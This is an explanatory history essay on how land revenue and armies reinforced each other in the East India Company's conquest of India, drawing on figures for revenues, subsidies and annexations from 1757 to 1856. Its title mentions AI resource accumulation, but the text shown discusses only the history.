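# How land revenue and armies fed each other in the East India Company's expansion, and what this says about AI accumulating resources

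## What was the East India Company, and how did it come to live on land tax?

The East India Company was a London trading company that by the 1850s ruled or controlled most of India. Elizabeth I gave its founders a charter in 1600, with a monopoly of English trade to the East Indies, and for a century and a half their successors bought cotton and silk cloth at a handful of Indian ports and shipped it home. Between 1757 and 1765 the Company won control of Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal Empire, and the power to tax its roughly thirty or forty million people. It kept fighting and adding territory for another ninety years. In 1858, after a great rebellion, the British Crown took over the government of India from the Company.

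### A company with shareholders and soldiers

The Company was a joint-stock company whose investors pooled their money and drew dividends from the profits. The form of it that conquered India dates from 1709, when two rival companies finished merging. Its monopoly depended on Parliament, which charged for it. According to *Government of India*, a legal history of British rule, the merged Company and its predecessors had lent the state £3.2 million by 1708, and the Company paid again at later renewals.

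Anyone with £500 of stock had a vote in the Court of Proprietors, the shareholders' assembly. The proprietors elected twenty-four directors every year from holders of at least £2,000. In 1773 Parliament raised the stockholding required to vote to £1,000 and gave directors four-year terms.

In India the Company had three governments, called presidencies, at Calcutta (for Bengal), Madras and Bombay. Each was run by a governor and a council of senior merchants, usually twelve to sixteen, who decided by majority vote. Each had its own army and accounts. Until 1773 no presidency answered to another. Parliament then put a governor-general at Calcutta and required Madras and Bombay to get his council's consent before going to war, though they could still act alone if waiting looked dangerous.

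London was months away by sea. Robert Clive, the governor of Bengal, reported his most important acquisition to the directors in a letter dated 30 September 1765. Their reply was dated 17 May 1766, and it then had to make the voyage back.

The Company's employees, whom it called servants, earned very low salaries. In the early eighteenth century a writer, the lowest grade, got £10 a year after five years in India. Servants made their fortunes by trading on their own account and by taking presents and bribes, so a governor's private interests could easily diverge from the Company's.

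The charters also let the Company raise troops and make war and peace. It formed its first small body of sepoys (Indian infantry under its own command) at Madras in 1748, during a war with France. By the early 1770s it was supporting an army of about 30,000 men.

### How a harvest became revenue

Indian states had long lived on a share of the harvest. The Mughal emperors claimed roughly a third of the crop, though practice varied widely from place to place. In Bengal the cultivator paid a zamindar, a local magnate who collected the tax, kept a portion and passed on the rest. A revenue minister, the diwan, supervised the zamindars for the state.

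Under Mughal practice, a zamindar had a right to collect from the land but did not own it. The cultivator and the state also had rights in the land, and the zamindar could sell only his own right to collect. English observers often took him for a landlord, and he did have some of a landlord's power, including a degree of policing over the peasants.

Any government that lived on land tax had to find out how much each estate could pay, and the people who knew had good reason to keep it to themselves. Roy (2023), in *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, describes how the Company tried to get round them by auctioning the right to collect the tax, expecting bids to reveal what bidders thought the land was worth. Moneyed outsiders usually won. The old zamindars still had a hold over their tenants and could obstruct the winners, so revenue stayed lower and less steady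 than the Company wanted. Warren Hastings, governor-general from 1773, proposed to survey the real value of the land first, but assigned only two junior officials and a few Indian assistants to a region of about forty million people.

In 1793, under the Permanent Settlement, the Company fixed the tax on each Bengal estate for ever, at a high level, and made the zamindar the estate's legal owner. If he failed to pay, he lost the estate. In much of southern India, officials later taxed the cultivators directly.

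Roy thinks the Company needed a large and dependable income to keep a standing army, and that it hesitated over the settlement of 1793 because it did not know what the zamindars could afford. Historians have mostly explained the settlement as English or French thinking about property that officials applied to Bengal. Roy objects that officials were already arguing over the idea in 1777, and would not have needed sixteen more years if they were only copying a European model. The delay is decent evidence that doctrine alone did not produce the settlement. Once the Company had fixed the tax demand in Bengal, most further growth in land revenue had to come from land somewhere else.

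### The Diwani, and who expected a share

In June 1757 Clive defeated the Nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey and replaced him with a man the Company chose. For the next few years the Company installed and removed nawabs without governing Bengal itself. In October 1764 its army beat a coalition of northern rulers at Buxar. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, who had little power left, granted the Company the Diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

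Under the Mughals, a diwan collected the revenue, paid the army, set aside enough for the nawab's government and sent the rest to Delhi. The Company's directors understood this. *Indian Finance in the Days of the Company* (Banerjea, 1928) quotes them as writing in May 1766, "This description of it is not the office we wish to execute." The Company would pay the emperor a fixed 2.6 million rupees a year and keep the remainder. The nawab kept control of the criminal courts and the police, and Indian officials continued to collect the revenue until 1772.

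Clive wanted the grant for military as well as financial reasons. Revenue that went to the Company could not pay for anyone else's army, and he told the directors that no future nawab would have the power or the riches to overthrow them.

Clive also sent them a forecast, which shows the difference between gross revenue, everything collected, and net revenue, what remains after costs. He expected Bengal to bring in about 250 lakhs in the coming year. He wrote that civil and military expenses would never exceed 60 lakhs in peacetime. The nawab's allowance would take another 42 lakhs and the emperor's tribute 26, leaving 122 lakhs, or about £1.65 million, as "clear gain".

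Many people wanted a share of the money. Shareholders pushed the dividend from 6 per cent to 10 in 1766 and then to 12½ in 1767, over the objections of the directors, who pointed to the Company's debts. At 12½ per cent, the dividend on a capital of about £3.2 million came to some £400,000 a year. The Company's employees had already been taking presents from Bengal's princes and notables, which a parliamentary committee later counted at £5.9 million between 1757 and 1766, excluding Clive's own reward after Plassey.

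The British government questioned whether a trading company had the right to own a province. Neill (2019), in *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767*, quotes William Pitt, then head of the ministry, who held that the state and the Company had captured the revenues jointly. Pitt thought the state was "equitably entitled to the larger share" because it had contributed more ships and men. But he was ill, his cabinet was divided, and up to a third of MPs held Company stock, by an estimate that Neill repeats. The government settled for a deal under which the Company would pay the Treasury £400,000 a year from February 1767, and Parliament would let it keep its territories and their revenues for two years. A second agreement in 1769 extended the terms for five more years. The annual payment was nearly a quarter of the surplus that Clive had forecast.

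Very little of that surplus was left over. The Company's annual expenses rose from £700,000 in 1765 to £1.7 million by 1773. It also used Bengal's taxes to buy the goods it sold in London, a practice known as the investment. Banerjea puts these purchases at £12.4 million between 1766 and 1780, and notes that the Company forced them through even in 1770–71, during a famine that killed perhaps a quarter to a third of the people of Bengal. Roy, however, argues that rising costs had used up the spare revenue within a few years of 1765, and that the Company then bought its cargoes on credit.

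In July 1772 the directors admitted that the Company was £1,293,000 short of what it had to pay over the next three months. The following year Parliament lent it £1.4 million, capped its dividend and suspended its £400,000 payments to the Treasury. By Banerjea's figures, the Treasury had received £2.17 million under the two agreements.

### The main wars and annexations

- 1757: Plassey. The Company became the power behind the Nawab of Bengal.
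- 1764–65: Buxar, followed by the Diwani.
- 1767–69 and 1780–84: first and second wars with Mysore, a strong state in the south. The Company gained little or no land.
- 1775–82: first war with the Marathas, a confederacy of states in western and central India. Again it gained little.
- 1790–92: third war with Mysore, which gave up about half its territory to the Company and its allies.
- 1798–99: Hyderabad agreed by treaty to pay for Company troops. A fourth war reduced Mysore to a dependent state.
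- 1801: Awadh, the large state west of Bihar, ceded Rohilkhand, Gorakhpur and part of the Doab, the plain between the Ganges and the Jumna.
- 1803–05: second Maratha war. The Company took Delhi, Agra and the rest of the Doab.
- 1814–16: war with Nepal, which lost Kumaon and Garhwal.
- 1817–18: third Maratha war, which ended Maratha power.
- 1824–26: first Burmese war. The Company took Assam, Arakan and Tenasserim.
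- 1839–42: first Afghan war. The Company lost an army and gained no land.
- 1843: annexation of Sindh.
- 1845–49: two wars with the Sikh state in the Punjab, ending in annexation.
- 1848–54: annexation of Satara, Jhansi, Nagpur and other dependent states whose rulers had died without a natural heir.
- 1852–53: second Burmese war and annexation of Lower Burma. Hyderabad handed over the district of Berar.
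- 1856: annexation of what remained of Awadh.

### The loop in its simplest form

Land revenue pays for troops, the troops win territory, and the territory adds land revenue, which pays for more troops. That is the loop.

Historians use the term "fiscal-military state" for a state whose taxation, borrowing and administration exist mainly to pay for war. The Company's governments in India fit this description fairly well. According to Banerjea, when Parliament renewed the Company's charter in 1813, it set the order in which the territorial revenues had to be spent. The cost of collection came first, then forts and soldiers, then interest on debt, and then civil government.

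This simple description of the loop leaves out the delay between spending and revenue. An army costs money from the day it marches, but a conquered district yields no revenue until the fighting has stopped, officials have assessed the land and the cultivators have brought in a crop. The Company often covered the gap by selling interest-bearing bonds to lenders in India. The presidencies raised this debt locally, and it was separate from what the Company owed in London.

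A conquered province raises gross revenue almost by definition, but it also needs judges, collectors and garrisons, and it usually brings a new frontier and new neighbours. If those cost more than the land brings in, each conquest leaves less money for the next war. The Company's accounts make it hard to tell whether this happened. According to *From Ledger to Budget*, a study of British fiscal imperialism in the period, the Company's bookkeeping never met the standard its own head office demanded. Until 1813 the Company did not properly separate its trade from its government, and when James Pennington examined the books for Parliament some twenty years later, he wrote of "the impossibility of arriving at any certain conclusion" about what the two sides owed each other.

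It is also unclear whether anyone intended the Company to conquer India. Clive meant to take the revenue of Bengal, and his letters explain why, but this does not show that he, the directors, or the shareholders who voted themselves a 12½ per cent dividend planned to take the rest of India. Letters took half a year to pass between the people who could start a war and the people who had to answer for its cost, and the two groups often wanted different things.

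## How did land tax become soldiers, and soldiers more land tax?

Officials decided how much land tax a district owed, collectors brought the money in, and paymasters gave it to soldiers. The soldiers won a war or frightened a neighbouring ruler into a treaty, and officials then assessed a new district. Each of these steps went wrong at one time or another.

### From the field to the treasury

Soldiers wanted coin, so a tax on crops was of little use to an army until the crops were turned into money. Northern India had long done this. *The Formation of British Land-Revenue Policy in the Ceded and Conquered Provinces* (Husain, 1964) describes how the emperor Akbar's officials in the sixteenth century measured the land, worked out its average produce and collected the state's one-third share in cash.

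By the late eighteenth century much of that system had decayed. In Awadh the nawab auctioned the right to collect the tax, usually for a year at a time. The winner, called an amil, paid 10 to 15 per cent of the revenue in advance, borrowing it from the bankers of Lucknow unless he was rich. A rival could take the post from him at any moment by offering the nawab a present and a higher bid, so he had good reason to take as much as he could from the cultivators quickly. One man told a Company official that he had been a peasant but had turned to robbery when nobody would let him harvest what he had sown.

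If an assessor asks for too much, the cultivators leave. The Company's first collector in Gorakhpur, in eastern Awadh, reported that 400,000 of them had left in one year. He is unlikely to have counted them, and as a new official he had some reason to make the previous regime look bad, but he also found many villages that existed only as names in the tax register. If the assessor asks for too little, intermediaries between the cultivators and the treasury keep the difference. In Bengal in the 1770s, according to Roy, the Company assumed that the zamindars were doing this with the help of the nawab's former officials. When a harvest failed, the government usually remitted tax, which reduced its revenue and did little for the starving.

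The Company also had taxes that did not depend on the harvest. Accounts laid before Parliament in 1830, and printed in the Journal of the House of Lords' *Affairs of the East India Company*, show that the Bengal presidency raised £10.26 million in 1809–10. About £3.9 million of this came from land in its older provinces and from Benares, and another £3.3 million came from provinces it had taken since 1801. Salt and opium brought in £2.6 million, a quarter of the total, so land tax paid for much of the army but not all of it.

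### Paying the army on time

The three armies cost £7.87 million in the same year, according to a companion account in the Journal of the House of Lords. That was nearly half of everything the three presidencies collected.

A standing army has to be paid in peace as well as in war, and unpaid troops may desert, mutiny or change sides. *Lord Wellesley's Administration continued, 1799–1802*, a chapter from an old British history that mostly admires the Company's rulers, uses this to defend one seizure of land, the Awadh cession of 1801. It argues that "the fidelity of the troops depended on punctual pay," and that punctual pay depended on territorial revenue in the hands of British officers. The same argument could have justified almost any other seizure just as well.

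The cash that paid for the army also had to cover interest on debt, which took £2.16 million in 1809–10, and the expenses of the Company's trade and London office. A government could therefore collect its taxes in full and still have no money when a regiment was due to march.

### How Bengal carried the other presidencies

Each of the three presidencies could spend more than its own income. The figures for 1809–10, in millions of pounds, show how much this mattered.

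| Presidency | Revenue | Charges | Military part of charges | Balance before interest | Interest on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 10.26 | 7.16 | 3.45 | +3.10 | 1.38 |
| Madras | 5.52 | 4.87 | 3.15 | +0.65 | 0.45 |
| Bombay | 0.69 | 1.75 | 1.28 | −1.06 | 0.32 |

Bombay's army alone cost nearly twice what the presidency collected. After paying interest, Bombay was £1.38 million short, while Madras had only £0.19 million to spare. Bengal made up the difference from the £1.72 million it had left after interest. By 1826–27, after the defeat of the Marathas, Bombay's revenue had almost quadrupled to £2.59 million, but it was still below the presidency's charges of £3.98 million.

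These transfers began decades before 1809. Roy notes that Bengal's spending on armies serving elsewhere and on support for other provinces had risen sharply by the mid-1770s. According to Husain, Bengal's revenues also helped support the Company's smaller colonies around the Indian Ocean.

In 1799 a transfer of this kind may have saved a campaign. The Company was about to attack Mysore for the fourth time, and the Nawab of the Carnatic, the coastal state around Madras, had promised 300,000 pagodas (about £120,000 at the rate used in the accounts) towards the army. The Madras government relied on his promise and spent what little it had on equipping the troops, but the nawab did not pay. *Lord Wellesley's Administration continued, 1799–1802* suggests that the result could have been disastrous if treasure had not arrived from Bengal. The army went on to take Seringapatam, the capital of Mysore.

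Such pooling works only while the richest member has a surplus. In 1825–26, during the first Burmese war, Bengal's own military charges rose to £6.81 million, about double the figure for 1809–10. Bengal had less than £0.5 million left before paying interest and was £0.85 million short afterwards. Bombay and Madras were also short that year, so no presidency had a surplus to cover Bengal's deficit.

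By 1809, most of the money that supported the weaker presidencies came from provinces the Company had taken since 1801. These provinces contributed about £2.18 million of Bengal's £3.10 million balance in the table, after the cost of collecting their revenue and governing them. The Company's older possessions contributed the other £0.92 million, which would not have covered Bombay's shortfall even before interest. This comparison overstates the new provinces' share, because the accounts put all of Bengal's troops under one heading, so the £2.18 million does not deduct the cost of any garrisons the new land needed.

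### Turning a victory into revenue

The war of 1803 shows how conquered land came under the Company's tax system. The Company took the districts around Saharanpur, Aligarh and Agra from Sindhia, the strongest of the Maratha rulers, and in the same year it obtained Bundelkhand, to the south. Its commander, Lord Lake, at first had authority over the districts taken from Sindhia, and revenue collectors worked under him. The Company did not extend its ordinary revenue and judicial regulations to these districts until 1805.

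In 1809–10 the conquered provinces under Bengal yielded £1.38 million. Collecting the revenue and governing the country cost £0.77 million, leaving £0.61 million, or 44 per cent. In the land that Awadh had ceded by treaty in 1801, 80 per cent of gross revenue was left after the same kinds of cost. The accounts do not explain the gap, and one year's figures cannot show that conquest was always more expensive. But taking land by treaty also saved the Company the cost of a campaign.

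Some wars, such as the Company's early wars with Mysore and the Marathas, brought in little or no land, but the Company still had to pay for the armies.

### Land instead of a subsidy

A treaty with an Indian ruler could give the Company money for troops and, later, territory. The ruler agreed to accept Company troops in or near his state and to pay a yearly subsidy for them. The troops protected him from his neighbours and sometimes from his own subjects. The Company commanded them at his expense, often close to a frontier it cared about.

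The ruler eventually cleared his obligation by handing over districts whose revenue matched the subsidy, and the army he had paid for made it impossible for him to refuse. The usual account is that he had first fallen into arrears, but in two of the largest cases, Awadh and the Carnatic, the ruler was paying his subsidy on time when the Company asked for his land.

### Awadh, 1798 to 1801

Awadh lay between Bengal and the powers of northern India, and had paid the Company large sums for years. Lord Cornwallis, an earlier governor-general, conceded that under Warren Hastings the Company had extorted 3.4 million rupees a year from Awadh without justification, according to James Mill's history of India (excerpted on the book-notes website book excerptise).

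In 1798 the Company put a new nawab, Saadat Ali, on the throne. By treaty he owed 76 lakhs a year, about a third of his revenue, for 13,000 Company troops. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general the same year, wanted him to have no army of his own.

*The History of British India* gives the fullest account of what Wellesley did. Mill, who wrote the text, was a severe critic of the Company, and Horace Wilson, who edited the 1848 edition, added footnotes that often contradict him. In January 1799 a deposed nawab named Wazir Ali killed the Company's representative at Benares and raised several thousand men in eastern Awadh. Saadat Ali, the reigning nawab, did not trust his own soldiers, some of whom joined the revolt, so he asked for British troops to guard him. Wellesley used this request as proof that Saadat Ali's army was worthless. He told his officials that the nawab should disband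 all of it and pay for more Company troops.

The extra troops would cost about 50 lakhs a year, on top of the 76 lakhs. Wellesley pointed out that the nawab, Saadat Ali, could find the money by dismissing his own men. When Saadat Ali delayed, Wellesley decided in November 1799 to march the regiments in without his consent and then charge him for them. The treaty allowed the Company to add troops at the nawab's expense when an occasion required it. Mill objected that Wellesley had used a clause about temporary reinforcements to set the size of the permanent force.

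Saadat Ali made much the same point. He wrote that, under the treaty, the Company would not increase the force without necessity and he kept control of his own subjects and troops. Wellesley had the letter returned as disrespectful.

One argument for a larger force in Awadh was the threat from Zaman Shah, the king of the Afghans. He had advanced as far as Lahore, and the Company feared that he would go on to Delhi. Mill thought the danger was mostly rumour. Wilson replied in a footnote that Zaman Shah himself had written to the British to announce the invasion. Wilson seems to be right about 1798, but Zaman Shah turned back in January 1799, ten months before the Company ordered the regiments into Awadh, and by 1801 his brother had overthrown him. Sindhia's army was a better reason for a larger force, since he had 30,000 or 40,000 trained men near the Awadh frontier.

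Money was not the reason, at least at first. In September 1799 the Resident, the Company's envoy at Lucknow, reported that Saadat Ali was determined to meet his obligations "with minute regularity". The Resident thought the nawab wanted to run his own country without interference. In November Saadat Ali offered to abdicate in favour of one of his sons. Wellesley welcomed the abdication but wanted the government to pass to the Company, and Saadat Ali withdrew the offer.

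Saadat Ali, the nawab, gave in and accepted the troops, and he began dismissing his own to pay for them. In November 1800 Wellesley sent a second body of men and a further bill. Saadat Ali answered that he could not promise the money until he knew what his revenues would bear, and he sent a schedule of them. Wellesley seized on this answer, replying that if the nawab might soon be unable to pay, the Company had a duty to step in before both of them were ruined. He told Saadat Ali either to hand over the whole government or to cede enough land to cover the cost of the entire British force.

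The nawab refused both and asked to go on a pilgrimage. Wellesley sent his brother Henry to persuade him. In the end, the Resident told the tax officials of the chosen districts to prepare to pay the Company instead, and the nawab signed on 10 November 1801.

The ceded districts had an assessed revenue of 135 lakhs a year. Saadat Ali had owed a subsidy of 76 lakhs when the dispute began, and the extra troops had raised the Company's demand to about 126 lakhs. The Company therefore took land worth about 9 lakhs a year more than its highest demand and nearly 60 lakhs more than the old subsidy. Saadat Ali kept territory worth a little over 100 lakhs a year.

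By the time the nawab of Awadh faced the final demand, he had paid for the regiments that surrounded him and dismissed many of the men who might have resisted them. He could have refused earlier, but only by relying on an army he did not trust. London could also have stopped the cession but chose not to. The directors were angry that Wellesley had given his brother a post that belonged to their regular civil service, but they approved of the treaty itself, which created thirty new appointments for that service.

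The Company still had to collect the money. Husain explains that the nawab's revenue records were unreliable, because the amils had taken whatever they could get, and nobody could produce better records quickly. Henry Wellesley, who governed the new districts at first, therefore fixed the tax for only three years from 1802–03. He planned two more short settlements and then a permanent one on the Bengal model, but the Company later decided against the permanent settlement.

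In 1809–10 the former Awadh districts, listed as "Oude" in the accounts, brought in £1.97 million gross, or £1.57 million after £0.40 million in civil costs. The treaty had valued them at 135 lakhs of rupees, which is £1.35 million at the accounts' rate of two shillings to the Bengal rupee, so gross revenue had risen by almost half. The comparison is rough because rupees of several values were in use. The increase was also not all land tax, since the detailed accounts in the Journal of the House of Lords include stamps, customs and old balances among the receipts of the ceded and conquered provinces.

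At the same conversion rate, £1.57 million was about twice the old subsidy, but the Company now had to pay for the troops itself. If they cost the 126 lakhs Wellesley had demanded, or about £1.26 million, the cession left some £300,000 a year for other purposes. The yield after civil costs reached £2.13 million in 1818–19, then fell to £1.41 million by 1826–27.

### Hyderabad and the Carnatic

In a treaty of 12 October 1800, the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad in the Deccan, gave the Company land in place of his cash subsidy. The land was to pay for an enlarged Company force, which Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026), a popular account, puts at eight battalions of infantry and two regiments of cavalry, with artillery. The Nizam gave up much of his freedom to deal with other states but went on governing the rest of his country. The exchange also had an attraction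 for him, since he could no longer fall behind on cash payments.

The Company took on the risk of bad harvests along with the revenue. In 1809–10 the Nizam's cession brought in £0.66 million, of which £0.57 million remained after civil costs. In 1826–27 it brought in £0.63 million before civil costs. The revenue was fairly steady but did not grow, unlike that of the Awadh districts in their first years.

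A treaty of 1792 required the nawab of the Carnatic to pay the Company a subsidy and pledged certain districts as security. He made the payments by borrowing at very high interest from Europeans at Madras, some of them apparently the Company's own employees, and gave his creditors the revenue of whole districts in return. The creditors' agents took all they could from the cultivators, and the tax base shrank while the subsidy kept arriving on time.

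In 1795 the governor of Madras tried to exchange the subsidy for the pledged districts, offering to cancel up to 100 lakhs of the nawab's debts to the Company. The creditors made the nawab refuse, because the exchange would have ended their profits. The governor proposed to use force, but the governor-general, Sir John Shore, would not allow it. For several years, then, private lending by Europeans at Madras kept the Company out of territory its directors wanted.

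The capture of Seringapatam in 1799 changed matters. The British found papers there that they said proved the nawab and his late father had corresponded secretly with Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore. *Lord Wellesley's Administration continued, 1799–1802* considers the evidence conclusive. But the Company had been asking for the land for four years before anyone found the papers, and the directors had already told their government in India to take over the Carnatic if war came. When the nawab died in 1801, his chosen heir refused to surrender the government. The Company offered the throne to a cousin, who accepted. He received a fifth of the revenue, and the Company took charge of the country. In 1809–10 the Carnatic yielded £1.21 million gross and £0.83 million after civil costs.

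Subsidies did not always end this way. Travancore, in the far south-west, paid the Company £89,498 every year from 1814–15 to 1826–27, and Mysore paid £280,000 almost every year from 1816–17. The Company went on taking the cash from both. Saadat Ali was paying just as regularly in 1799, but the governor-general wanted control of Awadh's army and was prepared to raise the bill until the nawab could not promise to pay it.

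## Why did this work for the Company and not for its Indian rivals?

The Company's Indian rivals also taxed farmers to pay soldiers, and they spent much of what they collected on war. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, estimates that around 1780 the Peshwa, the minister who headed the Maratha confederacy, spent about 80 per cent of his revenue on troops and forts. The estimates are 74 per cent for Awadh between 1784 and 1792, 40 to 80 per cent for Mysore in 1799, and over 40 per cent for Hyderabad. The Company's three presidencies averaged 81 per cent in 1796–97.

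These percentages are rough. Roy says in his notes that the Peshwa's revenue is an impression, that the Hyderabad figure rests on evidence from about 1830, and that he got the Mysore range by assuming what its soldiers earned. The Awadh figure consists of what the nawab paid the Company for his defence, and that money supported the Company's army. The Company's 81 per cent may be too high, because Roy may have taken a plain average of the three presidencies, which would give small Bombay as much weight as Bengal. A plain average gives 92 per cent for 1809–10, when the armies actually cost 48 per cent of the presidencies' combined revenue.

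Roy argues that Indian states lost revenue as they fought while the Company's revenue grew, which made the Company the only successful case of military fiscalism in eighteenth-century India. Roy (2013), in an article also called *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, attributes the Company's success to the interaction of taxable resources, its rivals' strategies and its own choice of institutions.

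### Who had the money

Roy's estimates of state income, in millions of pounds:

| | c. 1667 | 1707–09 | 1764 | 1800 | 1818 | 1853 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states in India | 26 | 38 | – | 22–29 | – | 34 |
| British India | – | – | 3 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Indian states together | 26 | 38 | – | 14–21 | – | 13 |
| Bengal, Bihar and Orissa before the Company | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| Awadh | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | 0.8 | – | 1.4 |
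| Hyderabad | – | 2.8 | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| The Peshwa | – | – | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | – |

British revenue grew sevenfold in ninety years, but much of the growth came from conquest, and a state that loses provinces also loses their taxes. The revenue totals are therefore partly a result of the victories they are meant to explain. Roy answers that the Indian states were losing control of the people who collected their taxes, as well as losing territory. A Company officer reported that the Peshwa was too weak to collect his instalments of land tax, and that landholders on his southern frontier paid him little or nothing.

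Roy's figure for the Indian states in 1800 is largely a guess. He had estimates for Awadh and some of the Maratha lands, and assumed that the states he had no data for earned between half and two-thirds of the total. Two other estimates put Maratha revenue alone at £12 million and £16 million. Roy thinks they hugely exaggerate what the Marathas could tax in the north, but he calculates that accepting them would raise the Indian states' income to £28–32 million. That is still less than the £38 million of 1707–09, but the Company's £8 million would bring the total for all India to £36–40 million, about what it had been a century earlier. If those estimates are right, state revenue in India did not collapse, and the Company took a growing share of it.

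The £0.8 million for Awadh also looks much too low, since the 1801 valuation comes to about £2.35 million for the whole country, including the ceded districts. Roy converted some of his Awadh figures at 2.9 Fyzabad rupees to one current rupee, which may explain the difference.

Bengal gives firmer evidence, because the Company increased its revenue there before it had many other provinces to tax. Bengal's revenue rose from £2.6 million in 1764 to £5.8 million in 1795. Roy thinks the land produced no more than before and that the whole increase came from the landlords.

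### The Gangetic plain

Bengal and Awadh lie on the plain of the Ganges, where land was possibly four times as productive as in the dry interior. Roy reasons that the cost of governing a country rises with its area, so a state that collects more from each square mile should have more left over for soldiers. His figures, in pounds per square mile, are these:

| Territory | 1780–1807 | 1853 |
|---|---|---|
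| Bengal | 52.0 (1795) | 72.4 |
| North-Western Provinces | – | 75.1 |
| Awadh | 24.1 (1781), 26.5 (1801) | 48.3 |
| The Peshwa's territory | 33.0–41.7 (1780) | – |
| Bombay presidency | – | 38.3 |
| Madras presidency | – | 38.3 |
| Mysore | 14.2 (1799) | 23.8 |
| Hyderabad | – | 18.8 |
| Punjab | – | 11.8 |
| Travancore | 30.9 (1807) | 56.5 |

The 1853 figures are easier to compare because they come from a single pamphlet. Roy pieced the earlier ones together from separate sources and, lacking a better measure, used the area of the later Bombay presidency for the Peshwa's lands. At least half of the Peshwa's cash also came from sources other than land revenue, so his high figure is weak evidence of how productive his land was.

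How heavily a government taxed must also have mattered, because soil does not explain all the differences in revenue, even in 1853. The Madras presidency governed a good deal of dry country, yet it collected twice as much revenue per square mile as Hyderabad and 60 per cent more than Mysore.

The nawabs of Bengal held the same fertile land before the Company did, so the land alone cannot explain the Company's success. Early in the eighteenth century, Murshid Quli Khan forced more tax out of the landlords, but his successor soon yielded to them. When the Marathas invaded in the 1740s, the nawab Alivardi Khan had to press many landlords into military service, which left him dependent on the people he most needed to tax.

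A later nawab, Mir Qasim, tried again in the early 1760s. According to Gordon's *The limited adoption of European-style military forces by eighteenth century rulers*, he raised 25,000 European-style infantry under a European commander, Walter Reinhard, together with a regiment of gunners. He also tried to bring the landlords under control. He had most of what Roy thinks made the Company successful, but the Company was already inside his province and beat him before his reforms had much time to work.

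Awadh is a poor test after 1765 because its treaties with the Company restricted its army and drained its revenue. Roy accepts that the Company partly caused the bankruptcy its officials later complained about. Before 1765, Awadh's nawabs had some success against rebellious landholders in the west, but the better-armed landholders in the east broke away. Rich land gave the ruler something to tax, but it also gave landlords the means to resist.

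### Paying soldiers in cash or in land

Most Indian rulers relied on cavalry, and a cavalryman's family hoped to earn a watan, a hereditary right to part of the tax from its home district. Gordon gives the example of Rataji Mane, who helped repel an attack on the southern kingdom of Bijapur. In 1666 the sultan rewarded him with rights over a place next to his family's existing lands. Mane later drove rival claimants out of nearby villages for the sultan.

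The ruler got local troops this way without paying them wages. But every grant gave away future revenue, and once a family had its watan, it rarely fought more than fifty miles from home. In the plains of Malwa, an area of about 120 miles by 150, more than eighty armed families had such rights. A long war could therefore leave a ruler poorer even if he won, unless he conquered land faster than he gave it away.

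For a time the Marathas did conquer fast enough. Their commanders in the north lived on local tribute and sent money home to Maharashtra, where the Peshwa's followers held land grants. In 1761 an Afghan-led coalition destroyed the main Maratha army at Panipat, north of Delhi, and stopped most of this expansion. The Marathas then lost much of their northern territory in the war of 1803, and Roy argues that the home provinces alone could not support the army.

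The Company paid its sepoys in cash and gave them no claim on a district's taxes. The Bengal army recruited mainly among the peasants of Awadh and Benares, so Awadh supplied the Company with soldiers as well as money. By the early nineteenth century, the Madras army also paid half-pay pensions after twenty-two years, and the Bengal army settled old and disabled soldiers on plots of land. In Mysore, Haidar Ali, the general who had seized power there in 1761, paid his cavalry fixed wages, but when money was short he paid them for fewer days and expected them to make up the difference by plunder.

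Better weapons explain little of the Company's success after the 1760s, because Indian rulers had begun to copy European guns and drill. Kaushik Roy (2011), in *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, describes the Company's own army as a mixture of British methods and Indian men, animals and money.

According to Gordon, few rulers fully replaced their cavalry with paid infantry because their nobles already held the revenue needed for wages, and infantry battles gave those nobles no chance to distinguish themselves and earn more. When Mahadji Sindhia built up his infantry in the 1780s, the Peshwa's newswriter at his court reported that Sindhia's Maratha horsemen were selling their horses and still could not pay their debts. The rulers who went furthest in replacing cavalry owed the least to an old nobility. Sindhia was an illegitimate heir, Tipu Sultan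 was the son of Haidar Ali, and Ranjit Singh, who united the Punjab, led a movement with a peasant base.

The Company had no hereditary cavalry to offend, and Roy similarly points out that it was an outsider. Gordon warns, though, that adopting the new system did not decide which states survived. Hundreds of small cavalry states lasted into the nineteenth century because they threatened the British less than Mysore or the Punjab did. But they survived as dependents, so their survival does not show that a state could expand while paying its soldiers in land rights.

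Roy's army figures appear to show the Company overtaking everyone:

| Army | Size |
|---|---|
| Marathas | 80,000 (1742); 70,000 (1761); 56,000 (1779); 50,000 (1803) |
| Mysore | 23,000 (1767); 45,000 (1780); 58,000 (1790) |
| Bengal under the nawabs | 25,000 (1742); 50,000 (1757) |
| Awadh | 61,200 (1792) |
| Company | 3,000 (1757); 35,000 (1779); 70,000 (late eighteenth century); 153,000 (1808); 130,000 (1832) |

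The numbers in the table aren't directly comparable. The Maratha numbers are for single battles, the Company's for 1808 and 1832 cover its whole standing army, and Awadh's is what the nawab might have raised if every landholder had sent his men. Roy notes that the Panipat numbers are unreliable and that the Marathas could never bring more than a third of their strength to one battle. That would put their total in 1803 at 150,000 or more, about the same as the Company's. But Roy thinks the Company had a much higher proportion of regular soldiers, while the Marathas came to depend on Pindaris, horsemen who avoided risk because they owned their mounts and got no compensation for losing them.

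### Making estates answer for the tax

In Bengal the Company changed the penalty for not paying land revenue. Under the nawabs, an official might take armed men to visit a zamindar in arrears, but he rarely took the estate unless he suspected disloyalty. By the 1770s officials in Calcutta were arguing that "the fear of the sale of their lands is the only probable instrument" for making zamindars pay.

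Under the Permanent Settlement, Regulation 14 of 1793 sent the land of landowners who defaulted on their tax to public auction, according to Banglapedia's *Revenue Sale Law, 1793*. The main law, reprinted by LatestLaws as *The Bengal Permanent Settlement Regulation, 1793*, also let owners transfer land without the government's permission. An auction cost less than sending soldiers, and the buyer took over the duty to pay the tax.

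It also broke up the largest estates. *The Permanent Settlement and the Landed Interests in Bengal* (Islam, 1973) found that a dozen great families had controlled just over half of Bengal's landed property, measured by the tax it owed. Banglapedia's entry *Permanent Settlement, The* states that most zamindari land went through the auctions. Bankers and officials bought much of it, and Roy thinks the armed and noble landlords disappeared within a few years.

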